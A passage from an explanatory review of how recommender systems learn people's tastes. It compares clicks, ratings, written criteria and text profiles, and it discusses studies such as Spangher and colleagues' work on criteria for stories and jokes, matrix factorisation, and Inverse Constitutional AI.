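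- Instagram: Users can see the topics behind their recommendations, which Instagram infers from their activity, and adjust them. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*, describes the June expansion. Users still can't ask for more posts from accounts they follow, as Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, points out.
- Facebook: Since October 2026, users have been able to add or remove interests by writing to a chatbot, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*. The control covers both the main feed and the short videos called Reels, as Sunil (2026), in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*, reports.

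These controls mostly cover topics, the part of a taste that people find easiest to state. A list of interests that includes "news" would be little help to the participant who wanted calm, well-sourced news. Requests on Threads also have a time limit, so they suit a mood or an event such as a baseball final better than a lasting taste.

Meta doesn't seem to have published any evidence that people like their feeds better after using these controls. The Bonsai researchers worry about "user agency theatre", in which a platform offers controls that few people use and that change little. Meta could test this by giving the controls to a random group of users, then asking people with and without them to rate the posts in their feeds a month later.

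### Clicks as examples that nobody meant to give

Without a written request, a platform learns mainly from clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. It treats these much like labels, although the person was usually just reading. Such data are plentiful, require no effort from the user, and are good for predicting what people will do next. *Bonsai* cites figures from Twitter showing that users the company kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

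People don't always want more of what they click on, though. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Each had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much they wanted similar posts in their ideal feed. Half the posts came from high-quality sources and half from low-quality ones, such as hyper-partisan pages and a site that spreads conspiracy theories.

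Participants gave significantly more coins to the high-quality posts but didn't engage with them significantly more. One person recalled liking a conspiracy post once and then getting a lot more of them.

Kim and colleagues excluded people who showed no such gap, so we can't tell from the study how common it is. It is also debatable which measure is closer to a person's taste. A timer and an instruction to act on instinct encourage careless clicks, while asking for an "ideal feed" encourages people to describe the reader they would like to be. The coins do force people to make trade-offs, but someone may sincerely give three to a science magazine and then never open it.

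In a second task, participants arranged up to 15 posts into a feed for an imaginary person, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. Their feeds were less similar to a ranking by total engagement than random feeds were. Most participants' top priorities were accuracy and a balance of views, but people may pick more wholesome news for a stranger than for themselves.

If a platform learns from everything people do on it, they also have to be careful about what they do. P6 in the Bonsai study was relieved that liking a post or replying to it no longer counted as a request for more. P8 complained that lingering on one post could fill a feed with similar ones.

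"Not interested" and "show less" buttons let people express a preference deliberately, but Carroll and colleagues cite research finding that people rarely use them and that the buttons often have little effect. Among the Bonsai participants, P15 said that Bluesky kept showing posts they had asked to see less of, while P13 thought that "not interested" worked well on Twitter.

One likely reason for the poor results is that a few button presses have little effect compared with thousands of clicks. Another is that a press, like any label, doesn't record why the user made it. P4 enjoyed one person's academic posts but had no interest in that person's frequent posts about football. Pressing "show less" on a football post might also remove the academic posts from P4's feed.

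## How much shared taste in stories, jokes and proofs can be put into written criteria

Many people who described a feed noticed what they had left out only when they saw the posts. It's hard to measure how much a description omits, because nobody has a complete record of the taste to compare it with. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this for groups' tastes in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They collected 2.8 million texts from code, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour, along with 317 million judgments people had already made about them. They then tested how well these judgments can be predicted from written criteria, compared with a model trained directly on the texts and judgments.

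Their 42 prediction tasks cover three kinds of judgment:

- Verdicts, where someone accepts or rejects a text. For example, a publisher takes a novel, or a person who asked a maths question online accepts an answer.
- Expert picks, where editors or judges choose a few texts from many, as in an annual list of the best very short stories.
- Crowd votes, such as upvotes for jokes on the forum site Reddit.

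These judgments are real votes that people cast outside the study, so the voters were not trying to please an experimenter or build an imaginary feed. But votes depend on more than taste. A good story may get few votes because it appeared when most readers were asleep.

### Three ways to predict an upvote

On Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, someone posts a premise and other people write stories based on it. Spangher and colleagues counted a story as liked if it scored at least 10. They collected equal numbers of liked and other stories, with similar lengths in both groups, and then built three predictors.

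The first uses only programs that check a text mechanically. For code, a program can check whether a proposed change breaks tests that used to pass. The checks for stories are cruder, such as measuring whether verbs become more frequent as the plot goes on.

The second predictor adds written criteria. One criterion for stories is that "micro-tension keeps pages turning", and one for maths answers is that every step of the argument is justified. A language model scores the text on one criterion at a time. A statistical model then learns from people's choices how much weight to give each score, so even this predictor isn't a purely written specification.

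The third, which the researchers call the full model, is an eight-billion-parameter language model trained on the texts and their outcomes. It needs no description of what makes a story good. If it predicts outcomes better than the criteria do, the group may share some preference that the criteria miss.

### Searching for criteria and estimating what the search missed

A poor list of criteria would make any taste look impossible to express, so Spangher and colleagues searched for a good one:

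1. A language model sees texts with their outcomes and proposes criteria that might explain the difference.
2. Another model scores the texts on these criteria, and the researchers check how well the scores predict the outcomes.
3. The first model sees texts that the criteria got wrong, and proposes more.
4. The search stops when new rounds barely improve the predictions.

The researchers also used 53,413 criteria that people had written in online rubrics, professional guidance and forum rules. For stories, using 144 criteria instead of 8 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and it appeared to be levelling off at 0.668.

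To estimate the value of criteria that the search had missed, they borrowed capture–recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals. If nearly every fish in a net already has a tag from an earlier catch, few fish remain uncaught. If most have no tag, there are many more in the lake. Here the fish are criteria, and the estimate is:

value still undiscovered ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

G is the amount the search has added to the AUC so far, and μ is the share of proposals in the last round that were new. For stories, G was 0.015 and μ was 0.367, so undiscovered criteria should add at most 0.015 × 0.367 / 0.633, or about 0.009, which would bring the AUC to 0.674.

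This assumes that a search finds the most valuable criteria first. To test this, the researchers cut past searches short and compared the estimate with what later rounds found. They report in their main text that the estimate held at all 30 points they tested, but their detailed results show that it held at only 18. Most failures came early in a search. A more serious problem is that adding criteria found by other published methods raised the AUC for stories to 0.703, well above both the supposed maximum and the level where the curve had seemed to flatten. One of these methods, ExperiGen, reached 0.689 without any of the original criteria. The estimate seems to describe what one search would probably find if it continued, which is less than people could put into words.

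### Cues that predict votes but aren't quality

The full model's score can also be inflated by patterns that have nothing to do with quality. Spangher and colleagues found an example in their own data on the Wigleaf Top 50, an annual list of very short stories. They had first downloaded the winners from live web pages and the other longlisted stories from a web archive, so a page's source predicted the winners with an AUC of 0.90. A simple model based on which words a story used scored 0.799, but only 0.541 after the researchers took every story from the archive.

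To look for such cues, the researchers used a program to shuffle all the words in the texts. A criterion that is supposed to measure pacing but still predicts votes after the shuffle must be measuring something else, perhaps length or vocabulary. They also compared texts of the same length, since a criterion that stops predicting votes among them was probably measuring length. A language model also judged whether each criterion concerned the quality of the work or just its circumstances. The researchers then deleted the cue from the texts, compared only texts that shared it, or statistically subtracted its effect from the model's scores.

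As a test, they added a footnote mark to 55% of liked jokes and 15% of the others. They wrote two criteria that depended on the mark, one of them disguised as "typographic closure after the punchline", and their procedure caught both.

Deciding which cues are spurious is harder. For jokes, the list included how familiar the joke was. But a reader who downvotes an old joke is expressing a reasonable taste, so subtracting familiarity removes part of what the study set out to measure.

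### The arithmetic for stories

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so Spangher and colleagues count only what lies above it:

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292 ≈ 57%

By this measure, the criteria carry 57% of the preference that the full model can predict. The corrections described above change the figure a good deal:

| | Criteria | Full model | Share the criteria carry |
|---|---|---|---|
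| Original comparison | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| After subtracting 70 spurious cues from the full model | 0.665 | 0.737 | 70% |
| With criteria from other searches added | 0.703 | 0.792 | 70% |
| The same, plus the allowance for undiscovered criteria | 0.712 | 0.792 | 73% |
| Both corrections together | 0.712 | 0.737 | 89% |

The last row is a rough calculation that Spangher and colleagues don't make. The added criteria may rely on some of the spurious cues, and subtracting the cues may also remove real quality. But the calculation suggests the true share for stories could be anywhere from a little over half to nearly all.

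Posting time is an even bigger problem. A story's posting time and position in the thread predict its votes with an AUC of 0.829, which is better than the model given the story itself. The full model isn't given the posting time, but early stories may differ in ways it can detect. Adding timing to the list of cues reduced the full model's advantage from 0.097 to 0.037. Comparing only stories with similar positions reduced it less, by about 30%. Some hidden cues also remain. For instance, popular stories more often contain a note that the author has edited them, though too few stories have one for this to explain much.

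The researchers subtracted spurious cues in this way for 13 tasks, and the full model still did better than the criteria in only three. They regard the other ten results as uninformative because the subtraction is deliberately severe. That's fair, but it leaves much stronger evidence of a gap for stories and for citations of research papers than for most of the other tasks.

### Why jokes were easier than stories

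Before this subtraction, criteria carry at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. These figures for whole fields hide large differences between tasks:

| What people judged | Programs | Criteria | Full model | Share the criteria carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answer accepted by the asker | 0.591 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 92% |
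| Votes for maths answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| BBC's most-read articles | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 86% |
| Code change accepted | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
| Joke upvotes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Story upvotes | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Citations of research papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |

Even in mathematics, criteria that checked correctness barely predicted which answer the asker would accept, with an AUC of 0.55 or less. Criteria about the argument's clarity and completeness predicted it better. An asker often has several correct answers to choose from and presumably accepts the one that is easiest to follow.

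Spangher and colleagues expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to express. Programs captured only about 30% of it in a typical task, but written criteria captured most of it. One useful criterion was whether a joke misdirects the listener before a reveal.

The strongest criterion for jokes, however, was "virality/shareability", which hardly explains what is funny. To apply it, the language model has to guess whether people will pass the joke on, which is close to guessing whether they will upvote it. A model trained on millions of jokes may guess well, but a person given the same criterion would learn very little about the forum's sense of humour. Whether a taste can be put into words therefore depends on who, or what, reads the criteria.

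Swapping the judge for other language models changed the AUC by at most 0.031, and rewriting the instructions to suit each judge raised it by up to 0.05, mostly in peer review. The judges were fairly small open models, and today's best models might do better with the same instructions. A larger full model might also do better, so it's unclear whether the gap would grow or shrink.

### Experts, crowds and communities

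Experts' picks were generally easier to put into written criteria than crowd votes. At machine-learning conferences, criteria captured 64% of what was predictable about which papers the organisers chose for a spotlight or a talk, 61% for which papers they accepted, and 58% for which ones other researchers later cited. Criteria also tended to miss more when more people took part in a judgment (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks). Spangher and colleagues see this as consistent with Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. Another explanation they suggest is that editors and juries prefer reasons they can state because they have to defend their choices.

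The fiction example is weaker evidence than it seems. The criteria predicted the Wigleaf list as well as the full model did, but both predicted it poorly, with AUCs of 0.605 and 0.593. A model that can hardly predict an editor's choices is of little use for judging whether the editor could put their taste into words. The number of people judging is also not the only difference between crowds and editors, since an early vote can bring a story more readers and more votes.

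Some taste looks inexpressible only because groups disagree. In one task, which used posts removed by moderators of four Reddit forums, the written criteria had an AUC of 0.606 when all four forums shared one set of weights, against 0.889 for the full model. When the researchers fitted separate weights for each forum, the same criteria reached between 0.696 and 0.837. The criteria were adequate, but moderators of different forums cared about different things. But splitting eight other tasks by topic, genre or agency did not close the gap between the criteria and the full model.

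### What the criteria missed

Two annotators read 50 texts per task that scored much higher with the full model than with the criteria, and compared them with texts whose two scores were closer. In 62% of the first group, they found something in the text itself that stood out, usually clear writing or a twist. In 22%, they found something that depended on comparison with other texts, mostly novelty.

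The annotators could name these qualities, but often couldn't describe them precisely enough for a model to detect them. For example, the criterion "has a surprising twist" is easy to write but covers both good and bad twists. Turning what the annotators had noticed into criteria closed no more than 0.025 of the gap.

Novelty is hard for a different reason, which is that the judge sees one text at a time, while the full model has trained on thousands from the same source. For citations, Spangher and colleagues also told the criteria-based model how well similar papers had done, which closed 46% of the gap without adding a criterion. People can easily say whether a paper's topic is fashionable, but only if they know what else is being published. Adding the same kind of information for jokes did not narrow the gap.

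Another experiment suggests that most of the preference the criteria missed can be put into words. A language model wrote a 60-word description of each story without seeing the votes, and the researchers trained a new model on the descriptions instead of the stories. With about 77,000 training stories, the new model reached an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a model trained on the stories. The descriptions kept 77% of the story-trained model's advantage over the criteria. In a smaller test, plain plot summaries without words of praise or blame did about as well.

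Most of what the criteria had missed was therefore in the events and tone of the story, which a short summary can convey. Nobody had managed to write down which events and tones readers like, but the model learned this from the votes. This favors combining words with labels over using either alone, because a system could store readable descriptions of items and learn from labels which descriptions a group prefers.

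Spangher and colleagues define the gap as what the full model learns and the criteria don't reproduce. They try to rule out explanations other than tacit knowledge one by one, but they don't claim to have shown that the gap is tacit knowledge. No voter, editor or specialist wrote criteria for the study, so a good editor might name something that every automatic search missed. But most people's lists would probably be much worse than 144 criteria that a computer had tested against thousands of votes, so the gap could be larger for an ordinary person writing a description.

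### Choosing between texts

An AUC gap matters most when a system has to pick something. Spangher and colleagues took groups of texts answering the same question or prompt and compared each predictor's top choice with the ones people had favoured. The full model did better in 13 of 16 tasks. For stories, its hit rate was 6.1 percentage points higher, and it was right about 1.5 times as often when the two predictors disagreed. This implies that only the full model picked a liked story in roughly 18 groups out of 100, and only the criteria-based predictor did in 12. For citations, the full model's hit rate was 17.1 points higher, and it was right 4.4 times as often when the two disagreed.

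The researchers also tested whether choosing by written criteria sacrifices the unwritten part of a taste. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. They used language models to write 18 texts for each prompt, added human-written ones, and ranked them all with both the full model and the criteria. On average, the full model's top-ranked text placed at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's top-ranked text placed at only about the 60th percentile of the full model's.

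For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria ranked first a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue and had plenty of escalation and payoff. The full model ranked higher a first-person account with no dialogue, which begins "I was never one for grand gestures". Across all the generated stories, the full model gave more weight to rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice than the criteria did.

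This fits the researchers' explanation that the full model can learn what the criteria measure, but the criteria can't capture everything the full model learns. But the evidence is weak, because no person judged the generated stories and both rankings could be wrong. The researchers also didn't test whether a writing model trained on the criteria produces worse stories.

### Other tests of rubrics for creative writing

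*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) used rubrics to train a small language model to write. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of texts, one written by the model before this training and one after. They preferred the trained model's text 70.5% of the time. Training on written criteria can evidently improve writing as people judge it, at least for a small model with plenty of room to improve. The comparison doesn't show whether training on human choices would have worked better, or whether much longer training on rubrics would eventually make the writing worse.

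Rubrics have done less well at predicting which of two texts people prefer. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested two rubric-based judges on WritingPreferenceBench, a collection of paired texts with human preferences. The judges agreed with people 60.3% and 63.2% of the time, compared with 61.0% for Claude 4 Opus, a 2025 model, without a rubric and 50% for guessing. The better judge had almost no advantage over Claude in fiction (60.9% against 60.1%) but a larger one in humour (61.0% against 54.2%), which fits the finding that jokes are easier to put into criteria than stories.

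Those scores are low considering that the human preferences already rest partly on written criteria. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), 11 professional evaluators spent eight hours learning a rubric, then scored each text for creativity, style and emotional resonance. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which introduced the collection, lists other questions they had to consider, such as whether a story's pacing works. People who learn the same rubric should be easier to predict with a rubric than ordinary readers are.

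The test set in *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) also relies partly on stated criteria. Screenwriters chose the better story in each of 500 pairs and justified their choices by criteria such as coherence, character consistency and dramatic impact. Having to give reasons could have changed some of their choices, as it did for the students choosing posters.

### Whose taste the percentages describe

Even criteria that scored perfectly would miss much of any one person's taste. Spangher and colleagues divide preference into what programs can check, what criteria add, what else the group shares, and a remainder. The remainder combines random noise with personal taste, so one reader's love of slow, plotless stories that the forum ignores is counted as noise. The paper's percentages cover only the first three parts.

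That remainder may be large. *LitBench* (2025) cites research in which expert writers largely agreed when they ranked poetry and prose, so shared taste does exist. But *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) notes that studies comparing AI and human writing contradict one another. In some, ordinary readers prefer the AI's text, even to Shakespeare, and in others, experts consistently prefer the human's. The paper attributes this to readers using different criteria, and models each reader's judgment as a weighted sum of features of the text, much as Morris and colleagues did for people choosing rental homes.

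If people differ mainly in how they weight the same features, a rubric could suit an individual too, as long as it is made for that person. *PREFINE* (2025) describes a system that generates a separate rubric for each user and revises stories to fit it. In a study with real users, its stories had an average rank of 1.35, ahead of two other methods at 1.98 and 2.67. Users who thought their rubric matched their preferences also tended to rate the stories higher. The researchers suggest that future versions let people choose or adjust their rubrics, so that users could correct a bad match directly.

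## Item ratings and written taste profiles, compared and converted into each other

A rubric made for one reader still requires a person or model to name the qualities that reader cares about. A film site can predict what a person will like without naming any qualities, using only star ratings from that person and many others. The standard method, matrix factorisation, gives every user and every film a short list of numbers. Multiplying a user's list by a film's list approximates how much that user likes that film (*Do LLMs Benefit from User and Item Embeddings in Recommendation Tasks?*, 2026).

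### Predicting a rating without knowing what the film is about

Suppose four people have rated four films, except that Dev hasn't seen film D:

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Cleo | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Dev | 5 | 2 | 4 | ? |

Treat three stars as neutral, and give each user two numbers (u₁ and u₂) and each film two numbers (f₁ and f₂):

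rating = 3 + u₁ × f₁ + u₂ × f₂

A computer can start with random numbers. It holds the films' numbers still while it finds the users' numbers that best fit the known ratings, then does the reverse, and repeats this until the fit stops improving. These numbers fit the table exactly:

| User | u₁ | u₂ | Film | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | A | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | −1 | B | 1 | −1 |
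| Cleo | 1 | 0 | C | −1 | 1 |
| Dev | 0.5 | 1.5 | D | −1 | −1 |

The prediction for Dev and film D is 3 − 0.5 − 1.5, or one star. The computer has no information about plots, actors or genres. Films A and C have something in common that Dev likes and Ben doesn't, but you can't tell from the second number what it is, and there may not be a word for it. If you flip the sign of every u₂ and f₂, or mix the two dimensions in certain other ways, all the predictions stay the same, so there's no reason to expect each dimension to match a concept that people use.

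*GenZ* (2025) looked for describable features behind the hidden numbers in Netflix ratings. One was a link to the film composer John Williams, which spans several genres and which a profile based on plots would miss. The hidden numbers predicted from such features had a similarity of about 0.59 to the real ones, where 1 would be a perfect match, so words recovered a good part of what the ratings had captured but left out a lot.

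The prediction for Dev depends entirely on Ana, Ben and Cleo, whose ratings are the only evidence of how film D relates to the others. A real site needs far more users, because most people have rated only a tiny fraction of its films.

The method also fails for someone who has just joined, which is called the cold-start problem. Suppose Emil has rated only film A, with five stars. His two numbers must then add up to 2, but they could be 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2, which predict five, three and one stars for film B, respectively. Systems usually favour small numbers when there are too few ratings to decide, so Emil would get 1 and 1 and a neutral prediction of three stars.

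### Five film titles or one paragraph

Emil could help by naming some favourite films or by describing what he likes. For *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders*, Sanner, Balog and colleagues (2023) collected both from the same 153 paid contractors. Each person wrote one short paragraph about the films they liked and another about those they disliked. They then named five films of each kind and wrote both paragraphs again with the titles in front of them.

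Everyone then rated 40 films. Twenty were random, ten came from a recommender that used the titles they had named, and ten came from a program that matched their description to Amazon reviews.

The researchers gave the titles to several conventional recommenders, which rely on other people's ratings. They also gave the titles, the first description or both to a version of Google's language model PaLM, along with three other people's preferences as examples. Each method ranked the films for each person, and the researchers scored the top ten with a measure called NDCG@10, on which a perfect order scores 1. A five-star film counts for 4, a four-star film for 2, a three-star film for 1 and anything lower for nothing, and a film counts for less the lower it is ranked.

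| What the method used | Random films | Films the person hadn't seen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random order) | 0.532 | 0.511 |
| Popularity | 0.624 | 0.534 |
| Five titles, with matrix factorisation | 0.644 | 0.573 |
| Five titles, with PaLM | 0.636 | 0.572 |
| Description, with PaLM | 0.650 | 0.571 |
| Titles and description, with PaLM | 0.640 | 0.570 |

A paragraph worked about as well as five titles, and people wrote it in a median of 67 seconds, compared with 174 for the titles. Using both didn't help. This is one of the cleanest comparisons between words and examples, because the same people supplied the paragraphs and the titles, and the same model read them.

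But the last four rows also score close to popularity, at least for the random films. The margins of error are about 0.03 or 0.04, although comparing methods person by person might be more precise. So a paragraph can replace five titles partly because five titles reveal little. The ratings are also a weak test of taste, because people had seen only 27% of the films and rated the rest from a picture and a short synopsis.

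The descriptions that Sanner and colleagues print are mostly about genre. One begins, "I like comedy movies because i feel happy whenever i watch them". People wrote a second description with their favourites on the screen, but it predicted their tastes no better than the first. The dietitians, by contrast, thought of new criteria after reading a chatbot's answers. The difference is presumably that people's own favourites don't surprise them.

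Sanner and colleagues also conclude that adding people's dislikes made no meaningful difference. The figures for titles support this. But the published scores for descriptions are identical with and without dislikes in every column, including the margins of error, which looks more like a copying mistake than a result.

### What people mention when they explain a particular choice

People come up with more than genres when they have a specific item in front of them. Schnabel, Ramos and Amershi (2020), in *Who doesn’t like dinosaurs?*, recruited 23 people through email lists at a large software company. They chose their favourites from 12 images and 12 articles, narrowed them down to three of each, and gave their reasons for keeping each one. The researchers sorted the reasons into four types and counted how often each came up:

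| Type of reason | Articles | Images |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own activities, plans and leanings | 95% | 70% |
| Something about the item, such as its tone or structure | 48% | 68% |
| People they know | 13% | 11% |
| Feelings, associations, curiosity and imagination | 32% | 77% |

The title comes from a participant who picked a photograph of origami. They wondered how the pieces held together, said they liked jigsaw puzzles and added, "who doesn't like dinosaurs". A system with only a label on the photograph might recommend paper cranes, but a wooden puzzle would be a better guess.

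Reasons of the last type are less useful, because "Reminds me of home" doesn't help a stranger choose the next photograph. Schnabel and colleagues describe such reactions as typically hard to articulate, and found them more than twice as common for images as for articles. A written profile should therefore work better for someone's taste in articles than for their taste in images, though the study didn't test that.

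The researchers asked only why people had kept things, so we learn little about dislikes from the study. The participants also explained choices they had already made, and some of their reasons may have been as wrong as those of the stocking shoppers. Still, Schnabel and colleagues used the types to design TellY, a questionnaire for new users that led to more accurate predictions than several standard methods and took users no more effort.

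### Combining ratings with text

Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026) argue in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* that written profiles are useful for more than getting a new user started. They compare three records of the same people's tastes: a table of users and items, free-form text profiles, and a table of features that a language model derives from the profiles. For films, a feature might be how much violence someone tolerates.

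For new users, predictions from text were substantially better than those from the user-item table, and they remained competitive as people's histories grew. The derived features kept most of the text's predictive power in a form people can read. Simple combinations of the text, the table and the derived features predicted best.

Sanner and colleagues found no such benefit from combining the two. One likely reason is that their participants supplied only five favourite titles, which may not have added much to a statement like "I like comedies". A long history can contain patterns that the person would never mention, like the one involving John Williams.

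A text profile tests whether people can put their tastes into words only if they wrote it themselves. *Large Language Model Driven Recommendation* (2024), a review of the field, distinguishes profiles that users write, as in Sanner's study, from profiles that a language model writes from their ratings. It reports that both kinds do at least as well as conventional methods for new users.

In *Language-Based User Profiles for Recommendation* (Dai, Zhou and Joachims, 2024), one language model read a person's film ratings and wrote a short profile, and another predicted the person's preferences from the profile alone. For new users, this could be more accurate than matrix factorisation, which predicts from the ratings directly. A profile can predict better than the ratings it summarises because the language model adds what it learned about films in training. Matrix factorisation uses only a table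 of ratings, but a language model can connect *Alien* to other films about people trapped with something dangerous, even if the user has rated none of them.

The model also often predicted at least as well from the summary as from the full rating history. So for these users at least, turning the ratings into a few sentences seems to have lost little that the model could use.

### A profile that its owner can correct

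Radlinski and colleagues argue for written profiles that users can edit, and their argument doesn't depend on better predictions. They want the system to recommend items from the text alone. If it also kept a hidden list of numbers representing the user's tastes, someone could delete a sentence about prison films from their profile and still have those films recommended to them.

In one of their invented examples, a person has enjoyed the Cambridge Beer Festival, so the system writes that they like beer events and recommends a tour of the Heineken brewery. The person explains that they make their own beer and enjoy microbreweries, and the system recommends a tour with the small brewer Mikkeller instead. In the film version, the viewer adds that they like Pixar films but have seen them all. High ratings for Pixar films would have led a ratings-based system to recommend more of them.

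A person can also delete from a written profile a passing interest that the system mistook for a lasting one, or ask for what they would like to watch more of instead of what they have watched. They could also take the text to another service, whereas a list of hidden numbers is meaningless outside the system that produced it. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write summaries for this purpose and found that they transferred well to other tasks and other models.

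Radlinski and colleagues admit that a longer profile can hold more of a person's taste but takes more effort to check. People will make that effort only if their edits visibly improve the recommendations.

This conflicts with what Cruz and colleagues found. If text and ratings together predict best, a platform that wants the best predictions will keep using the ratings, and users will be able to read and correct only part of what determines their recommendations. *Textual User Taste* (2026), which is about commercial recommender systems, treats written profiles and numbers learned from behaviour as complementary, and most companies will probably use both. A compromise would be to let the user's explicit corrections override the numbers, so that a deleted interest stays deleted.

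### Turning comparisons into sentences

When someone has already made a lot of choices, a system can work backwards and write sentences that explain them. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, did this with comparisons between chatbot answers. In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution. They reversed the process and looked for the list that best reproduces judgments people have already made:

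1. A language model sees each pair of answers with the person's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. The model applies each principle to all the pairs, and the researchers count how often it picks the answer the person chose.
5. The principles with the best record become the constitution.

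A language model can already predict fairly well which chatbot answers most people prefer, so a constitution can add little on ordinary data. To test constitutions on harder data, the researchers reversed the choices in a set of human comparisons, as if everyone preferred the worse answer. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution. With one written from 65 pairs, it matched 66% of the choices in new pairs.

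This shows that a few sentences can carry an unusual taste from one set of examples to another. But 66% is far from complete, and a fully reversed taste is easy to describe, since "prefer the worse answer" covers most of it. Findeis and colleagues also wrote constitutions for two individual users, who had made only 9 and 12 comparisons. Each constitution fitted its own user's choices better than the other user's, but the researchers had no held-out choices to test them on.

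They call a constitution a "lossy" compression of the judgments, and different lists of principles may explain the same choices equally well. A principle can also predict a choice without being the reason for it. For example, preferring the answer that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" agreed with people's choices about 57% of the time in two large collections, though hardly anyone would describe their taste that way. The agreement might reflect a real liking for thorough answers, or a habit of mistaking length for quality.

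### Finding the features before asking what people like

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, use a three-step method, examining how answers differ before looking at which ones people chose. They studied seven collections of comparisons, leaving out questions with right answers, such as maths problems.

First, a model turns each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and the researchers subtract one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four for each pair. Because it can use so few at a time, each feature tends to stand for a recurring difference, such as only one answer having emojis.

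Second, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what they have in common. To check the description, another model uses it to pick the answer with more of the feature in each of 300 new pairs. The researchers keep the description only if these picks match the feature's actual values better than chance.

Third, a statistical model estimates how each feature affects people's choices among answers of similar length:

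P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × feature + c × difference in length)))

If two answers are otherwise evenly matched and b is 0.4, increasing the feature by one standard unit raises A's chance of winning from 50% to about 60%.

The results differed between groups. On LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and some of the refused requests were for toxic content. Informality and jokes helped answers on Reddit but hurt them in two of the other collections.

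### How much of the preference the features carry

Using all the features together, Movva and colleagues predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672. A language model trained directly on the answers and choices reached 0.766. Counting only what lies above guessing, the features carry

(0.672 − 0.5) / (0.766 − 0.5) = 0.172 / 0.266 ≈ 65%

The paper gives 67%, probably because it averages the shares for the separate collections. This figure is within the range Spangher and colleagues found for written criteria.

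Some of the missing third can be described. The features also had 84% of the predictive power of the lists of numbers they came from, which puts the lists' AUC at roughly 0.705. About 0.03 of the gap arose when the researchers reduced the lists to a few features. The other 0.06 was already missing from the lists, which may have been too crude.

However, the 67% figure comes from a prediction that uses the features' exact numerical values, which a phrase like "uses informal, colloquial language or slang" only approximates. Movva and colleagues say that short descriptions rarely capture a feature fully. Someone who had only the sentences would probably predict less well.

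They also checked the features against reasons that people had written for 5,000 of their choices. A language model judged that 60.4% of the reasons matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive ones. This shows that the features are differences people notice. It's weaker evidence that the features caused the choices, since someone inventing a reason would probably name a visible difference too.

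A written description of people's tastes can mislead even when the statistics behind it are right. In a dataset called Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability mostly had nothing to do with the question. "Dislikes irrelevant advice about sustainability" would therefore be closer to the truth than "doesn't care about the environment", which would also be surprising in a group where 75% described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Readers couldn't work this out from the feature's name and score alone.

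Most of these results describe groups, but individuals disagreed about some features more than others. By far the most divisive was whether an answer used paragraphs or bullet points. Most people preferred bullets, but the researchers estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning this preference alone from up to 16 of a person's conversations improved predictions of their other choices by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but the person could understand exactly what the system had changed.

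### Whether people endorse the sentences written about them

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, went further and showed people the sentences. They start from the problem that two films differ in thousands of ways, so one choice between them can't reveal which difference mattered. Their solution is to find a short list of differences that people plausibly care about:

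1. A program samples pairs of films, some similar and some very different.
2. A language model lists reasons for choosing each film over the other.
3. The model condenses the reasons into ten named dimensions. One is emotional depth, with *Meet the Spartans* at the low end and *The Color Purple* at the high end.
4. The model compares films on each dimension, and a Bradley–Terry model turns these comparisons into scores.
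5. Each film already has a list of 4,096 numbers representing its description, and a statistical model finds the combination of them that best matches each dimension's scores.

The system can then estimate ten weights from a person's choices instead of 4,096, and put each weight into words.

In one experiment, 449 people each made 20 choices between films. In another, 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas. Using the ten named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than using ten random ones, by 6.8 percentage points for films and 8.1 for dilemmas. The named dimensions also matched or beat a stronger baseline, the ten unnamed dimensions that capture the most variation between the options, even though for films the named ones captured less than half as much of the variation. With only 20 choices per person, restricting the system to dimensions it could name did not make its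 predictions worse.

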